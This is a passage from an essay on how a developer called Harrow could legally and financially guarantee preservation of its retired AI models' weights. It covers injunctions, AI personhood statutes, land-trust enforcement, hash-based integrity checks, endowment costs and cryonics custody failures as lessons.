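An order to keep the files is far more useful than damages, but only if it comes before the deletion. Suppose the charity that holds Harrow's easement learns on a Monday that the new owner will wipe the drives on Friday. It can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or so. The charity must show that it has a plausible case, that money cannot repair the harm it faces, and that this harm outweighs the inconvenience to the owner. The last two points are easy to show, because deletion is final and storing the files for another month costs almost nothing. The judge then holds a fuller hearing on whether the order should last until trial.

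The court may require the charity to put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. The security should be small if the order only delays a deletion, but no charity could afford the security for an order that holds up a $2 billion sale. The charity should therefore ask the judge to forbid the deletion and let the sale proceed.

Attorneys general sometimes act for collections. The attorney general of Michigan defended Detroit's art, and England's argued for the Wedgwood pottery, but both collections were famous. An office that oversees thousands of charities is unlikely to take an interest in ten encrypted files. Still, the office needs no money from the trust and will outlast most charities, so Harrow's trustee should send it a short report every year.

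Consumer regulators, ordinary shareholders and users have weak claims or little reason to act, so Harrow needs to name its enforcers and fund them.

### Why a model cannot sue

If models have interests, the model itself has the most at stake, but American law gives it no way to sue. The nearest precedent is a negligence claim that the director of an Oregon rescue organisation filed in 2018 in the name of Justice, a horse whose former owner had pleaded guilty to neglect. The Oregon Court of Appeals rejected the claim in *Justice v. Vercher* (2022) because only human beings and entities created by legislatures can sue under the state's common law. A baby can sue through a guardian because it is already a legal person, but, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the judges found no statute that let a court appoint a guardian for an animal.

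The judges left any change to the legislature, as the ABA Journal reports. Several legislatures have instead excluded AI from legal personhood, some before that decision and some after. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids every governmental entity, including the courts, to recognise AI as a legal person. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) traces this law and a similar one that Idaho passed in 2022. North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill and only defined the word "person", Liebman explains, though commentators often list the state alongside Utah and Idaho. Tennessee amended its definition in April 2026 to exclude AI, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

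More such laws may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood, and James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) describes a similar plan. The main legal challenge is the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which argues that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026. If the challengers win, Utah's courts could consider AI personhood again, but the ruling would not make any model a person.

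None of this stops a human from suing to protect a model. Liebman notes that animals can benefit from property held in trust even though they are not legal persons. Justice's rescuer had created a trust for the horse, according to Midpage's *Justice v. Vercher*. A trustee can buy hay with the trust's money, and sue anyone who steals it, without a court having to decide whether the horse is a legal person.

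Harrow's trust works the same way, through its two enforcers. The trust document should avoid calling the models beneficiaries, because the Utah statute defines personhood partly as having legal rights, and a Utah judge might refuse to recognise a right that belonged to a model.

Even if a retired model had legal personhood, someone else would have to watch for breaches and act on them, because a file that nobody is running cannot learn of a plan to delete it or instruct a lawyer. But the law may change within the life of the trust. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade, and it proposes that these statutes expire unless legislators renew them. Harrow could let its enforcers appoint a representative for the models' own interests if the law ever allows one.

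### How well land trusts enforce easements

Land trusts, the charities that own protected land or hold easements over it, have long experience of enforcing duties against reluctant owners. Rissman and Butsic (2010), in *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas*, surveyed 205 of them and found that nearly half (97) had faced a legal challenge or a violation. Of those, 26 had at least once forgone legal action they would have considered if they had had more money. One employee told the researchers that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with". Half the land trusts surveyed had annual budgets of $60,000 or less, 37% had only volunteers, and 64% had no endowment for looking after their land.

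Limited staff also restricts how much checking easement holders can do. *Managing Landowner Succession on Conservation Easements* (Kazer, Rissman and colleagues, 2022) finds that many holders depend on landowners to comply voluntarily.

Holders that do fight rarely lose. Rissman and Butsic's respondents reported only one defeat in a major dispute. The Land Trust Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025) puts the loss rate at about 1% for Terrafirma, an insurance scheme that has paid more than $9.2 million towards over 350 disputes since 2013. But land trusts choose which cases to fight and often settle, so these figures are little guide to the violations that trusts missed or let pass.

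Disputes are also becoming more common. Terrafirma received 1.9 claims per thousand parcels in 2013 and 16.7 in 2024. Part of this increase may come from land trusts learning to report problems early, since Terrafirma rejects late claims. Serious claims, which cost more than $5,000 to resolve, rose less steeply, from 0.5 per thousand parcels in 2013 to 1.4 in 2022.

Later owners cause much of the trouble with easements, and Harrow should expect the same. They account for 47% of the claims Terrafirma has covered, compared with 14% for the owners who granted the easements. WeConservePA reports that an older study of 15 litigated violations found that the original owner had committed none of them. In Rissman and Butsic's survey, major problems came to light an average of seven years after the land was first protected. So Harrow's enforcers may have nothing to do for years and then suddenly need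 a lawyer.

Owners can also try to have an easement transferred to a holder less likely to enforce it. Rissman and Butsic describe a wealthy landowner whose easement passed to another organisation that he thought would interpret it more leniently. A neighbouring owner heard about this and asked for the same transfer, which the land trust refused. Harrow's easement already requires a second charity's consent before the holder can release it, and it should require the same consent before the holder can transfer it.

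Most disputes are affordable. Terrafirma has paid an average of $26,105 for each claim involving a later owner. But the Alliance knows of about 17 cases that cost more than the insurance limit of $500,000, including at least one over $3 million. It suggests that an uninsured land trust hold at least $750,000 in reserve. No similar insurance appears to exist for model weights, so Harrow should give its enforcers a legal fund of at least $750,000.

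### How anyone would know

A holder sometimes has to act fast. In one of Rissman and Butsic's cases, a land trust's coordinator visited a forest every Thursday to look for trespassers. One Friday a friend told him that workers were moving rocks there, and the land trust's lawyer applied for an injunction the same day. Land trusts can also inspect distant property from satellite or aerial images, as the Minnesota Land Trust's *Conservation Stewardship* explains. Neither neighbours nor images would reveal the deletion of weights, because it is invisible from outside the building.

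Harrow's easement therefore relies on published hashes and the yearly random-string test. A hash tree would allow much more frequent checks of the encrypted copies in the archive. The archive would split each 2-terabyte file into two million one-megabyte blocks and hash each block. It would then hash the results in pairs, repeat this until a single hash remained, and publish that hash.

Anyone can now ask to see a block chosen at random. The archive sends the block with about 21 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The requester's computer combines the block with these hashes and checks that the result matches the published hash. The archive cannot fake a missing block that passes this check, and the block reveals nothing about the model because it is encrypted. If 1% of the blocks were missing, the chance that 500 random requests would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^500, or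 more than 99%. If only one block were damaged, the requests would probably not include it, so the archive still needs to check the whole file once a year.

Regular checks matter because the archive can repair a damaged copy only while a good one remains. Suppose each of three copies has a 2% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. If the archive checks every year and replaces any failed copy, the chance of losing all three over 25 years is about 0.02%, compared with about 6% if nobody checks.

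Tests cannot prevent a deliberate deletion. An owner who deletes a model at a random time between yearly tests will go undetected for six months on average. The duty to give notice before a sale or deletion is thus more useful than any test, but a dishonest owner will ignore it. Besides arranging for a warning from the cloud provider, Harrow can add two safeguards:

- A senior officer of the owner signs a yearly statement that the copies exist and that nobody plans to delete them.
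- The holder gives the owner's engineers a confidential way to report a planned deletion, and the owner promises not to punish them for using it.

An engineer who makes such a report is the nearest equivalent to the coordinator's friend.

### What ten models cost to keep

The table below estimates what an independent archive would spend each year to keep three copies of Harrow's ten models, 60 terabytes in all. The storage figure uses the upper limit of the estimate in *Model weight preservation*, $100 a year for each copy of a model. The other figures are round-number assumptions for an American archive in 2026.

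An endowment is a sum large enough to pay a yearly cost from its investment returns forever. Its size is the yearly cost divided by the rate of return after inflation. Every $1,000 of yearly cost requires $25,000 if that rate is 4%, or $50,000 if it is 2%.

| Item | Yearly cost | Endowment at 4% | Endowment at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for 60 terabytes | $3,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Copying to new drives every five years | $2,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
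| Integrity checks | $5,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Security: three vaults, insurance, key holders | $30,000 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Staff: one half-time engineer | $80,000 | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Trustee, enforcers and accounts | $20,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$140,000** | **$3,500,000** | **$7,000,000** |

The engineer accounts for 57% of the total and storage for only 2%. If the price of storage tripled, the total would rise by about 4%. Salaries are a greater risk because they tend to rise faster than other prices. If the engineer's pay rose one percentage point a year faster than inflation, the endowment would have to be about $4.2 million at a 4% return, and $11 million at 2%.

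Developers would save a lot by sharing an archive, because people and vaults cost much more than drives. If ten developers of Harrow's size shared one full-time engineer, the three vaults and the trustee, each would pay about $31,000 a year, including its own storage, copying and checks. To fund that, each would need an endowment of $775,000 at 4% or $1.55 million at 2%. An eleventh model from Harrow would add only $300 a year for storage.

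Harrow is the obvious party to pay, because it made the pledge and, for now, has the money. It should pay early, because a cash endowment, unlike an encrypted copy, reduces what creditors can recover by its full amount. If a bankruptcy trustee took back a late payment, the archive would be left with models it couldn't afford to keep.

### Files that somebody can still use

An archive could keep every weight intact for fifty years and still be unable to run the models. Besides the code for the layers, it needs:

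- the tokenizer, a small program that cuts text into fragments and gives each one a number;
- documentation of the file format, the settings and the way the model expects a conversation to be laid out;
- a set of questions with the original model's answers, to show whether a later reconstruction works.

The tokenizer is easy to forget because it is so small. With the wrong one, the model would receive the numbers for different text fragments and produce nonsense, even if every weight were correct.

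Hardware is harder to preserve than any of these. A 2-terabyte model needs at least ten processors with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more, to leave working space. Processors in a vault would decay, and by 2060 there might be nobody who knows how to repair them. The archive should instead keep a second version of the code, written as plainly as possible for ordinary computers.

That version would be very slow. An ordinary computer could read the weights from its drives as it needed them, at perhaps 10 gigabytes a second. If the model used all its weights for every fragment of text, each fragment would take 200 seconds and a 300-fragment answer about 17 hours. A historian could accept that wait for a few questions. For longer studies, the archive could rent sixteen modern processors. At an assumed $4 an hour each, they would cost $64 an hour, which the archive could charge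 to the researchers.

Harrow's engineers have to write the plain code and documentation while they still remember how the models work. If each model takes one engineer a month, at $30,000 a month, the work for all ten models has a one-time cost of $300,000, as much as a century of storage at the rate in the table. With the $750,000 legal fund and the endowment, Harrow's total is $4.55 million at a 4% return or $8.05 million at 2%. Either amount is less than 0.3% of what Harrow has borrowed.

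### What happened at Chatsworth

Cryonics organisations are among the few that have tried to keep something indefinitely on behalf of someone who cannot complain. They freeze people after legal death, hoping that later medicine will revive them. Whether or not revival is possible, the organisations' history is useful evidence about how long-term custody fails.

Perry (1992) reconstructs the early cryonics cases. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, bought an underground vault in a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. In May 1970 he lowered into it a capsule containing four bodies, which needed regular refills of liquid nitrogen. The relatives stopped paying. Nelson later testified that he maintained the capsule for another year and a half, and Perry concludes that he then quietly let the bodies thaw. A second capsule, holding three bodies, failed by about 1974 and had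 been without nitrogen for "a long interval" when somebody checked it. Nelson's operation ended in 1979, when the last two bodies were removed and reporters described the state of the vault.

Relatives sued, and in 1981, years too late to save the bodies, a Los Angeles court awarded them $928,594, according to the magazine Cryonics. The insurer of a mortician who had worked with Nelson paid $400,000. Nelson paid lawyers about $18,000 but nothing towards the judgment.

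Of 17 documented cryonic freezings up to 1973, all but one failed. Perry attributes most of the failures to a lack of money, since the organisations usually depended on relatives to keep paying and the relatives lost interest, moved away or ran short of funds. The exception was James Bedford, whose son looked after his capsule for about two decades.

Preservation sometimes failed for reasons other than money. At a vault in New Jersey, a widower stored his wife's body with another in a capsule that he checked only every seven weeks. The capsule had no instruments to show its temperature or nitrogen level. After repeated failures, he gave up in 1980 and had both bodies buried.

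Harrow's models are easier to preserve than frozen bodies. An offline drive can survive for months or years after a missed payment, while a capsule without nitrogen soon warms up. Models can also be copied, unlike bodies. But files in a cloud account, like the bodies at Chatsworth, can be lost soon after payments stop. Relying on Harrow's successor to pay a yearly storage fee would repeat the arrangement with the relatives, except that the successor would have less emotional reason to keep paying.

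### Alcor's separate trust

Alcor, an Arizona cryonics organisation, avoids periodic payments by requiring the full price when a person is frozen, which life insurance usually covers. Part of this money goes into a common fund, and *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* explains that the fund's interest is meant to pay for care for as long as necessary.

Alcor at first kept the fund in its ordinary accounts. By late 1991 the fund held nearly $1 million, and the board worried that someone suing Alcor might take it or that Alcor itself might spend it in a bad year. Alcor created a separate Patient Care Trust in 1997 and made it irrevocable in 1999. The process took almost eight years, partly because the frozen patients have no legal existence and could not be beneficiaries. Alcor became the beneficiary instead, which gives it the right to enforce the trust.

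Alcor's trust has five unpaid trustees, who cannot be Alcor employees. All must have arranged to be frozen, and three must normally have a relative or partner already in storage. Harrow could likewise choose enforcers with their own reasons to want the models kept, such as historians whose research depends on them. But it should not copy Alcor's choice of itself as beneficiary. Alcor also appoints the trustees, so if it failed or changed its mind, the trust would lose its natural enforcer. Harrow's trust names independent enforcers for this reason.

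Alcor's trust and a related body set up in 2016 together held almost $18 million at the end of 2019. But even a lump sum can be too small if the price is fixed long before payment. *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* estimated in 2011 that seven of the nine new cases Alcor could expect each year would be underfunded, by a total of $380,000, because members' insurance had not kept up with costs. Harrow will retire more models, so it should agree to pay the actual cost of each deposit at the time rather than a sum fixed in 2026.

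Investments can also fall. Alcor's main investment account lost 13% during 2022, shrinking from $18.9 million to $16.4 million. After a similar fall, Harrow's $3.5 million would be about $3.05 million, and the archive would need 4.6% of it each year instead of 4%. The trust document should therefore specify what the trustee cuts first. The trustee can reduce the engineer's hours for a few years, but the drives, copying and checks, which together cost $10,000 a year, must continue. If another archive gave the drives free shelf space, a fund that had shrunk to $250,000 could still cover that $10,000 at a 4% return.
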